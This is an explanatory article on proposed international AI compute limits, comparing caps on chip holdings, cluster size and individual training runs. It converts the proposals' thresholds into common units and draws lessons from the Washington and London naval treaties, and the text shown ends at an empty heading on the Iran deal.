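# Limits on chip holdings and cluster size compared with limits on individual AI training runs

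## What each limit counts: chips, clusters and training runs

Limits on computing power are a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Developers build the most capable AI systems by running very large calculations on specialised chips. These chips are expensive and few firms can make them, so some researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict the chips or how their owners use them. Some proposals limit how much chip capacity a country may hold, or how much of it anyone may connect into a single machine. Others limit how much computation may be used to train any one AI model. No international agreement of either kind was in force in early December 2026. The two kinds of limit use different units, and a good deal of confusion about them comes from treating a number in one unit as if it were in the other.

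### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Building or using a model consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. Any processor can do this, but an AI chip is specialised for it, with a great many units that work in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as prominent examples.

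Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, chips adjust the model's parameters a little at a time until it predicts a very large body of text or other data well. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by showing it worked examples, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the model, with its parameters fixed, to compute an answer or the next action in a task. The same chips can do pre-training, post-training and inference.

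Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. The model first produces many attempts, which is inference, and the chips then update its parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and lists reinforcement learning and self-play among the examples. This definition probably covers the attempts as well as the updates. A treaty that counted only the updates could miss much of the computation.

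Large training runs have also needed fast connections between chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with high-bandwidth links, working for weeks or months through thousands or millions of updates. In the usual arrangement, each chip works on its own slice of the data, and the chips must combine their results before the next update begins. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is two terabytes, which would take almost eleven minutes to send over a link of 25 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 updates, the transfers alone would take two years. Links inside a data centre are far faster, so developers have put the chips for one run close together. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange results rarely, loosens this constraint.

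Shavit points out that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does. One group of chips can process a user's question without waiting for other groups.

### Units

FLOP is a number of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most of the literature uses as its standard of comparison, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s (Scher and colleagues give 989 trillion).

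The number of bits matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations in a second as 16-bit ones, so a bare figure in FLOP/s means little until one knows the format. US export controls get round this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length. The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

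TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because chip makers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. An H100 does 495 trillion such steps at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The rule's main control level is 4,800, and the H100 is more than three times over it.

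An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whichever chips supply it. Analysts calculate it differently. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed or TPP. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, reasoning that 8-bit formats are now widely used. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. The choice usually makes little difference, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed.

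The figure 15,840 (15,824 without rounding) confuses readers of the treaty drafts because it is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, of sixteen H100s. The two happen to match because TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations, which is 16 here.

All these units measure theoretical arithmetic speed. How well a chip serves users also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A cap in H100-equivalents could therefore stay the same while the inference capacity it allows rose considerably.

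### The formula that links them

The computation in a training run is a product of four terms:

FLOP of a run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because chips run below their peak speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Netlib, a long-standing repository of numerical software, defines peak speed in *Theoretical Peak Performance* as the speed "that the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed". Scher and colleagues assume 50% of peak when they estimate training costs, and the example here uses 40%.

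Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so the run comes to

100,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6 ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP.

If the developer had used 8-bit numbers throughout, the chips would have done about twice as many operations in the same 90 days, or about 6×10^26. Scher and colleagues count whichever is higher, the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, so that a developer cannot lower the total by choosing a different number format.

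| Hardware and time | FLOP at full peak | FLOP at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, one day | 8.6×10^19 | 3.4×10^19 |
| One H100, one year | 3.1×10^22 | 1.2×10^22 |
| 1,000 H100s, one year | 3.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 100,000 H100s, 90 days | 7.7×10^26 | 3.1×10^26 |

For a given amount of computation, training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s would do the same work in 900 days and a million would do it in nine, if the network kept up and the chips ran at the same share of their peak speed. Neither assumption is reliable at the extremes, but the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

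### Four kinds of limit

A holdings cap limits the total stock of AI chip capacity that a state, or those within its territory, may have. The natural unit is the H100-equivalent. Chips count towards the cap whether they are training models, serving customers or switched off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total is out of date, because Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's later figures.

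A cluster cap limits how much computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, anyone may network together or place in one facility. It doesn't limit how many such clusters a country builds or how long each one runs, so it affects training only by making runs take longer. Under a cap of 1,000 H100s, a single cluster at 40% of peak would need almost 25 years to finish the 3×10^26 run above. By the same reasoning, Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, because an illegally large run on so few chips would be infeasibly slow. By the formula, 16 H100s at full peak take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

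A run cap limits the total FLOP that a developer may use in any single training run, regardless of the hardware. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 H100s reaches the limit in 29 days, and a developer with 1,000 reaches it in about eight years. The cap does not limit how many runs a country carries out at the same time, and it does not cover inference.

A registration threshold is a size above which owners must declare chips, or developers must declare runs, and accept monitoring. It forbids nothing by itself. Drafters can attach one to any of the three caps, and many do. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above one level and requires developers to report runs and seek approval above a level a hundred times lower.

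Other papers draw the distinction between hardware and work in different terms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a treaty can express its threshold as total FLOP or as FLOP/s. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separate two violations that inspectors might look for: a training run above a FLOP threshold, and a data centre above a limit on capacity or networking. Shavit mentions that a rule on training could also be written in chip-hours. The 100,000-chip example comes to 216 million H100-hours, which inspectors can calculate without estimating the uncertain share of peak performance that the chips reached.

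How much of the growth in training computation each cap would restrain depends on where that growth has come from. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. A cluster cap in H100-equivalents would restrain growth from more chips and faster chips, but not from longer runs. A cap on the number of chips, with no adjustment for speed, would restrain only the 40% that came from more chips. This is a good reason to write hardware limits in H100-equivalents or TPP.

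### Hard cases

A cap on chip holdings can count chips by location, ownership or use. If a firm in one country rents 100,000 H100s in another, a cap by location counts them against the host country, a cap by ownership counts them against the landlord, who may be based in a third country, and a cap by use counts them against the tenant. Epoch AI estimates these quantities separately. Its customs-based figures, which follow location, place 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* instead estimates how much capacity the leading developers use, which it distinguishes from how much they own.

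A cap on the chips located in each country is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to evade, because a developer can rent chips in another country. A cap on training runs can bind both the developer and the data-centre operator. The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each party to stop prohibited runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, which could cover a developer in one country and an operator in another. To address rented chips, Koopmanschap and Barten list customer checks by cloud providers and restrictions on cloud access for states outside the agreement.

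Training in instalments is mainly a problem for run caps. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, save the parameters, and resume months later for another 9×10^25. Each run is legal, but together they use 1.8×10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this with a separate limit on post-training, set at a tenth of their main limit. They also treat all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training, so nobody can use the full main limit to extend an old model. However, they do not add successive post-training runs together, so ten instalments just under the lower limit would come close to the main one. Inspectors would have to approve instalments of that size in advance, which helps, but smaller ones need no approval. A stronger definition would count all the computation that has gone into a model's parameters, but it would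 require a trustworthy record of the model's history.

The definition of a cluster determines whether linked sites are counted together. If two linked buildings 100 kilometres apart each hold 50,000 H100s, they are two clusters of 50,000 under a definition based on location, but a single cluster of 100,000 under one based on joint work. Scher and colleagues count chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The third test legally covers slower links too, but an inspector who finds one small site still has to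 show that it was working with others.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) raise the related difficulty that a developer could split one large run into sub-tasks that each respect the cluster limit. They conclude that states should adopt networking limits only together with measures that track or limit total computation over time. A run cap avoids the problem of defining a cluster, since both sites contribute to one total for one model. A holdings cap also avoids it, since it counts 100,000 chips either way.

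Last, some chips may be idle. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, but cautions that they may take more time to come online, so any estimate of a national stock will include some idle hardware. Idle chips count in full toward a holdings cap but not toward a run cap, where the seconds in the formula are zero. Whether they count toward a cluster cap depends on how it defines a cluster. Unconnected chips crated in one warehouse have no network, but they would meet the same-place test in Scher and colleagues' draft. That draft also provides for chips to stay switched off while inspectors continuously verify that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the same arrangement for cases where monitoring cannot give enough assurance about what the chips are computing.

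The case for counting idle chips rests on breakout time, which is how long a state that abandoned a limit would need to do what the limit had forbidden. A state could store a million H100s for years without breaking a cap on training runs. Once it had installed and networked the chips, it could train a 3×10^26 FLOP model in about nine days.

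## The proposed limits compared in one unit

Published proposals state their limits in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s, which makes them hard to compare. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the thresholds of eight proposals in July 2026, but only four give numbers. The other four, including the paper by Wasil and colleagues, deal with verification and leave the threshold open. The four caps on training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, and the drafters disagree almost as much about what should accompany the cap.

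### What each proposal would ban, license or register

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limits. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. For runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban, a developer must show inspectors the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country can refuse, so this is much stricter than registration.

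The draft treaty allows clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared and monitored facilities. In 2026, MIRI added a limit on the cluster's memory to this definition. The draft sets no maximum size for monitored clusters, so a company could keep half a million H100s in one monitored building if it used them for permitted work, such as running existing models. However, the treaty's technical body could slow the chips or the links between them to make prohibited training easier to tell from inference. It may also approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In an emergency, its director may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

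In a paper subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^25 FLOP. That figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's table, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. The table shows no lower tier or speed limit for this proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper also lists hardware measures, including FLOP ceilings built into chips, limits on the links between chips, and production quotas.

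*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) combines a cap on training runs with a limit on computing speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and would require licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. Post-training would also need a licence if it made the model more capable, whatever its FLOP count. An earlier draft that Miotti helped to write, described in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, was simpler. Its main provision banned developing AI systems above a set amount of computation.

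Anthony Aguirre also chose 10^27 FLOP, but he applies the cap to all the computation behind any single output of a model. He proposes this in *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute. The essay's *Appendixes* explain how to trace the computation backwards. The total includes the computation used to produce the output, train and fine-tune the model, prepare its data, and train any larger model that supplied some of that data. The trace stops where a person made a significant change to the input.

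Two instalments of 6×10^26 FLOP would therefore break Aguirre's cap, although each is below it. Unlike the other three, this run cap also covers inference, so a long task could break it too. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP has 10^26 left for any one chain of work. At the highest speed Aguirre allows, it would use that up in less than twelve days, unless a person stepped in with substantial new input.

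Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to how fast a model may run, though Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists it beside Miotti's 10^19 as if both limited the size of a facility. *Close the gates* (2023), an earlier version of his essay, already called for such a bound. For a model working steadily on one task, he treats the rate as roughly the full speed of the cluster. But when a data centre answers a million unrelated users, no conversation depends on the others, so his definition seems to count each one separately, and the whole site could run well above 10^20 FLOP/s without breaking the limit.

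Aguirre requires any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives usage data and can withhold the next allotment of computation. He sets no ceiling on the size of a training cluster. Developers must also register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a database. Koopmanschap and Barten describe both lower thresholds as licensing, but *Keep the Future Human* requires permission for the cluster and only registration for the run.

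Other proposals would use a threshold only to trigger scrutiny. The treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out* requires audits above a compute threshold and lets a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project whose risks they find unacceptable. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports above two thresholds, which the law firm Fenwick gives in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* as 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP/s for single data centres with 100-gigabit-per-second networking.

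### The conversion

The table gives each speed limit in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing the limit by the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the run limit by the speed limit gives the time a facility exactly at the speed limit would take to reach the run limit at full speed.

| Proposal | Above the line | Run limit (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Time to run limit |
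|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Run banned; cluster must be monitored | 10^24 | 1.6×10^16 | 16 | 2 years |
| Scher and colleagues | Run needs approval; cluster must be monitored | 10^22 | 1.6×10^16 | 16 | 7.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Banned | 10^25 | none given | none given | n/a |
| Miotti and colleagues | Banned | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10,100 | 3.2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10^25 | 10^17 | 101 | 3.2 years |
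| *Keep the Future Human* | Banned (speed limit applies to running models) | 10^27 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 116 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Run registered; cluster needs permission | 10^25 | 10^18 | 1,010 | 116 days |
| 2023 US executive order | Report | 10^26 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 11.6 days |

The table's assumption that facilities run at full speed is less unrealistic than it sounds, because 8-bit operations run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A facility training in 8-bit at half of its peak speed does as many operations as the table assumes. Scher and colleagues calculate their 7.3 days and two years this way. A facility running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take 289 days instead of the table's 116, and almost eight years instead of 3.2.

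The number of chips a speed limit allows also depends on the number format. If inspectors count 8-bit operations, 10^20 FLOP/s is only about 50,000 H100s. Aguirre leaves the counting rules to standards bodies, and one of his notes seems to mix formats. It equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This implies that a B200 is ten times as fast, probably because the note uses the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers and the B200's speed on much shorter ones.

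Miotti and colleagues' speed limit constrains training more than their run cap does. A facility of 10,100 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak does about 3.5×10^25 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what the run cap allows. A developer who respected the speed limit could approach the cap of 10^27 FLOP only by training one model for years or by combining several sites.

The 116 days in Aguirre's rows do not limit training in the same way. With the governor's permission, a developer could use a million H100s and reach 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% of peak. But Aguirre suggests that chip makers could enforce the speed limit by giving each chip a fixed list of other chips it may connect to, and that method might restrict training clusters too.

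Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100-equivalents depends on their low cap on training runs. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, unmonitored clusters could have up to about 16,000 H100-equivalents with the same two-year margin.

### Why the authors chose these numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest explanation for setting limits in FLOP. MIRI's staff would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model is trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts.

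It is hard to infer how dangerous a model will be from the FLOP used to train it. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to experiments, predict how a model's error in guessing text falls as training computation rises. They give little information about which tasks the model will be able to do, and they hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how many FLOP would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work. MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

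Given that uncertainty, MIRI chose a low cap. It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24, so the cap falls below models that many people already use. MIRI expected a delay of one or two years before any agreement took effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. It gave little weight to one argument for a higher cap, that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are far easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run. It concedes that monitors probably cannot reliably find clusters of 16 H100s.

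The lower limits have more practical reasons behind them. A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the 10^22 FLOP line by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend. Scher and colleagues say that limit might have to drop to eight. They added the limit on post-training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it can limit how much more computation goes into improving them.

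One objection to the cap is that it forbids training runs that experience suggests are safe, since dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already exist and none has caused a catastrophe. MIRI agrees that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it, but argues that the cap has to hold for years against methods nobody has invented yet. This is a reasonable argument for setting the cap below the frontier. It doesn't settle how far below, and MIRI says it isn't tied to the specific figures. The low cap would also restrict smaller developers. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which a start-up could afford. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion.

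Aguirre's reasoning in *Keep the Future Human* is much shorter. When he wrote, 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model, and he expected the figure to change as researchers learned how capability grows with computation. He wanted hard, unambiguous limits that would affect only a few large companies.

Much of the gap between his cap and that of Scher and colleagues exists because the two are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, would prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at roughly human level across intellectual work, that is powerful enough to disrupt society. To deal with that risk, he relies on safety regulation and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm without proof of fault. Models at least ten times below his caps would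 be exempt from strict liability. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so they pair their cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all frontier development through a single international body, but he thinks it needs more political will than his own plan.

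### Caps on chips themselves

None of the four proposals sets a numerical limit on the chips a state may hold. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in all eight proposals into categories, none of which is a cap on national chip stocks. The closest category is caps on chip production, which they found in two proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Scher and colleagues. The main exception outside this literature was an American export rule, since withdrawn, that set chip quotas for many countries.

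The treaty text by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. It gives no figure, so "cap" overstates what it does. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. Member states could otherwise buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, as long as the chips went into monitored facilities. Buying chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole Council, because a factory can supply a state with chips for many years after the state leaves the treaty.

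A production cap indirectly limits the world's total holdings. If factories make a fixed quantity of chips each year and each chip lasts a fixed number of years, the total stock settles at the product of the two. With chips lasting four years, holding the world's stock at 15 million H100-equivalents would mean making 3.75 million a year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone ran at more than twice that rate in the third quarter of 2026. A production cap also would not determine which states got the chips, so one state could still build up a large share.

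Scher and colleagues write that states could go further and ban the production of new AI chips if monitoring factories or controlling smuggling proved infeasible. They also consider the objection that leaving existing chips in place makes breakout too quick. They estimate that decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI models that appear safe.

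## Arms-control precedents: warship size and fleet tonnage

Most of the AI drafts limit the size of a training run or a cluster but not a country's total stock of chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, used both kinds of limit. For battleships, it limited the size of each ship and the total tonnage of each navy. For cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scouted and guarded trade, it limited only the size of each ship. The navies behaved very differently in the two classes.

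A limit on the size of each warship resembles a cap on cluster size, since both restrict the largest single unit. It resembles a cap on training runs more loosely, because a run is an event rather than an object. A limit on a fleet's total tonnage resembles a cap on chip holdings. These comparisons are inferences from the wording of the limits.

### What the Washington treaty limited

The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), a volume of the State Department's published records. It defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches. (A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals its own weight.)

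| Class | Limit per ship | Total for Britain and the US, each | Total for Japan | Total for France and Italy, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (two may reach 33,000), 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Cruisers and other warships | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | none | none | none |

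The capital-ship totals are exact multiples of the 35,000-ton limit per ship. They allowed Britain and the United States 15 battleships of that size each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

These totals applied to replacement ships, so they did not limit existing fleets immediately. The treaty names 70 existing ships that the five powers could keep, and Britain's 22 came to 580,450 tons, well over its eventual allowance. The United States, Britain and Japan had to sink, break up or convert into targets almost all their other capital ships, including unfinished ones. A navy could replace a capital ship only 20 years after its completion, and with a few listed exceptions nobody could start building a replacement before November 1931. In a note to their draft AI agreement, Scher and colleagues mention the treaty's list of ships to be scrapped. The pause in building is arguably a closer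 parallel to their optional limit on new chip production.

The battleship limits held for the three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. Britain started its two permitted new ships in 1922, and none of the three countries began another until the treaty expired. Britain laid the keels of two battleships the next day, 1 January 1937.

### The missing cruiser total

Most cruisers of the First World War displaced around 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The treaty's ceiling was about twice that size, because Britain had recently built several cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons and did not want to scrap them.

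Navies soon built cruisers up to the size limit. The publisher's summary of *Warships After London*, a naval history from Pen & Sword, describes a competition in "treaty cruisers" of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and another in submarines. France and Japan in particular used these classes to compensate for their smaller battleship allowances. By 1930 the United States planned to have 15 heavy cruisers by 1935, with a combined displacement of 150,000 tons. That is an average of 10,000 tons per ship, the maximum allowed.

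In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva but failed to agree on a cruiser total. Britain had long trade routes and wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small. The United States wanted a lower total and, because it had few overseas bases, large ships with long range. Any single tonnage figure would have favoured one of the two navies.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 solved this by dividing cruisers into two groups by their guns and giving each group its own limit on total tonnage. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, hosts the text as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

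| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |
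| All four classes | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons | 69.8% |

The negotiators also wrote an exchange rate into the treaty. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up, so a ton of heavy cruiser counted for about one and a half tons of light cruiser. If it gave up all three, its cruiser total came to 338,998 tons, almost equal to Britain's 339,000. A chip cap written in H100-equivalents needs a similar exchange rate between chip types.

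The 1930 London treaty also closed a gap in the carrier rules. The Washington treaty had defined a carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the carrier total, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons, to use the exemption. The London treaty counted any carrier "whatever its displacement". A cap on AI clusters that ignored everything below some size would similarly encourage building clusters under that size.

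Some of the London limits were higher than the fleets that existed at the time. According to *The London Naval Conference*, by the British museum Eden Camp, the United States then started a programme to build cruisers up to its limit. A cap on chip holdings set above current stocks could likewise lead holders to acquire chips up to the cap.

An AI treaty with only per-unit limits would probably repeat the cruiser pattern. Under a cluster cap, developers who wanted more capacity would build many clusters of the maximum permitted size. This could be worse than the naval case, because ten linked clusters might work as one large cluster, while ten treaty cruisers could not combine into a battleship.

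Even with the cruiser race, the treaty did some good. It pushed the competition from battleships into cruisers, which cost much less and were less decisive because they could not stand up to battleships in a fight. A cluster cap might have a similar benefit if many medium-sized clusters turned out to be less dangerous than a few enormous ones.

### Bargaining over ratios

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by proposing that the United States scrap 846,000 tons of built, unfinished and planned ships if Britain scrapped 583,000 and Japan 449,000, according to the arms-control blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). The resulting battleship ratio between the American, British and Japanese navies was 5:5:3.

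Many Japanese naval officers wanted 70% of the American total. They reasoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50% larger than the defending fleet, so 70% would be slightly more than Japan needed to defend itself and 60% would be too little. The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60%. As the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, he saw that a limit on Japan's navy would also reduce the American fleet that threatened it. Without a treaty, the much richer United States could have built far more ships than Japan.

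The treaty also benefited Japan by freezing fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American possessions of Guam and the Philippines. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, Japan accepted the ratio in return for the American promise not to fortify Guam. The freeze mattered because a fleet could use less of its strength in the western Pacific without a base there.

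In 1930 Japan again asked for 70% of American tonnage. It got 69.8% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the class its navy cared about most. The United States softened the heavy-cruiser limit by agreeing to build its last three ships of that class slowly, so Japan would have 72% of American heavy-cruiser tonnage until 1936. This did not satisfy the treaty's opponents in Japan. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi later that year, after a bitter dispute over whether the government had overridden the navy.

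Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. In the talks that followed, it proposed the same ceiling for every navy, which Britain and the United States refused, and it walked out of the next conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that set no national totals but limited the size and guns of each ship, such as 23,000 tons for a carrier (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). It also banned new capital ships below 17,500 tons until 1943, leaving a gap between cruisers and battleships so that countries could not gradually build cruisers up to battleship size.

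The powers could still agree on limits per ship after they had stopped agreeing on each navy's share of tonnage. A limit per ship is the same for every navy, while a total for each navy ranks them. This suggests that caps on AI training runs and cluster size avoid a dispute over ranking that a cap on chip holdings cannot. Salib (2026) already raises this issue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, saying that China would not accept permanent second place.

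Writers on AI treaties draw opposite lessons from Japan's exit. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, argues against any binding AI limits. It says that Japan left in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, while its former partners had reorganised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. This account fits the treaty's terms poorly, because a party had to give two years' notice and the treaty then lapsed for every party, so the others were free to build from the same day as Japan. The account fits better if it means the 1936 treaty, under which three powers restricted the size of their ships and Japan did not, though the three used an escape clause in 1938 to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

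In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls the Washington treaty a relative success. He thinks it is relevant to a limit on training computation because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. Partly because of this record, he would leave out a right of withdrawal if every state able to develop frontier AI had signed. If some had not, he would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The London treaty dealt with outsiders by allowing its limits to loosen, which kept it in force. France and Italy did not accept its cruiser totals, so any of the three bound powers that felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding could raise its own total, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

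### Tonnage on trust

Neither treaty provided for inspection. Each power told the others when it laid a ship's keel and when it finished the ship, and gave the displacement, length, width and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water).

Several powers cheated on the tonnage limits. Italy declared its four Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. It declared the battleship *Littorio*, begun in 1934, at 35,000 tons and built it at over 40,000. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers exceeded the limit by about a tenth. The United States stretched the rules by declaring the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each and leaving out roughly 3,000 more. It argued that a clause allowing existing ships extra protection against air and submarine attack also covered the carriers.

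Rival navies could not easily judge a warship's treaty weight by looking at it. The treaties measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully crewed and armed but without fuel or reserve water, and ships do not go to sea in that condition. An extra 1,000 tons would lower a hull the size of the American cruiser *Pensacola*, 570 feet long and 65 feet wide at the waterline, by only about 16 inches, while full tanks lowered it by more than three feet. An observer on the quay therefore could not tell a slightly overweight cruiser from a legal one carrying more fuel.

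Most known violations while the treaties were in force exceeded the limits by 10 to 20%. Cheating on this scale affected the quality of individual ships much more than the balance between navies. Similarly, a state that hides a tenth of its chips, or trains a model with a tenth more computation than it admits, gains little. Compliance with limits on chips or training would be harder to check, however, because warships could be observed in port, while inspectors would have to find the data centres.

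### Three limits at once: the Iran deal

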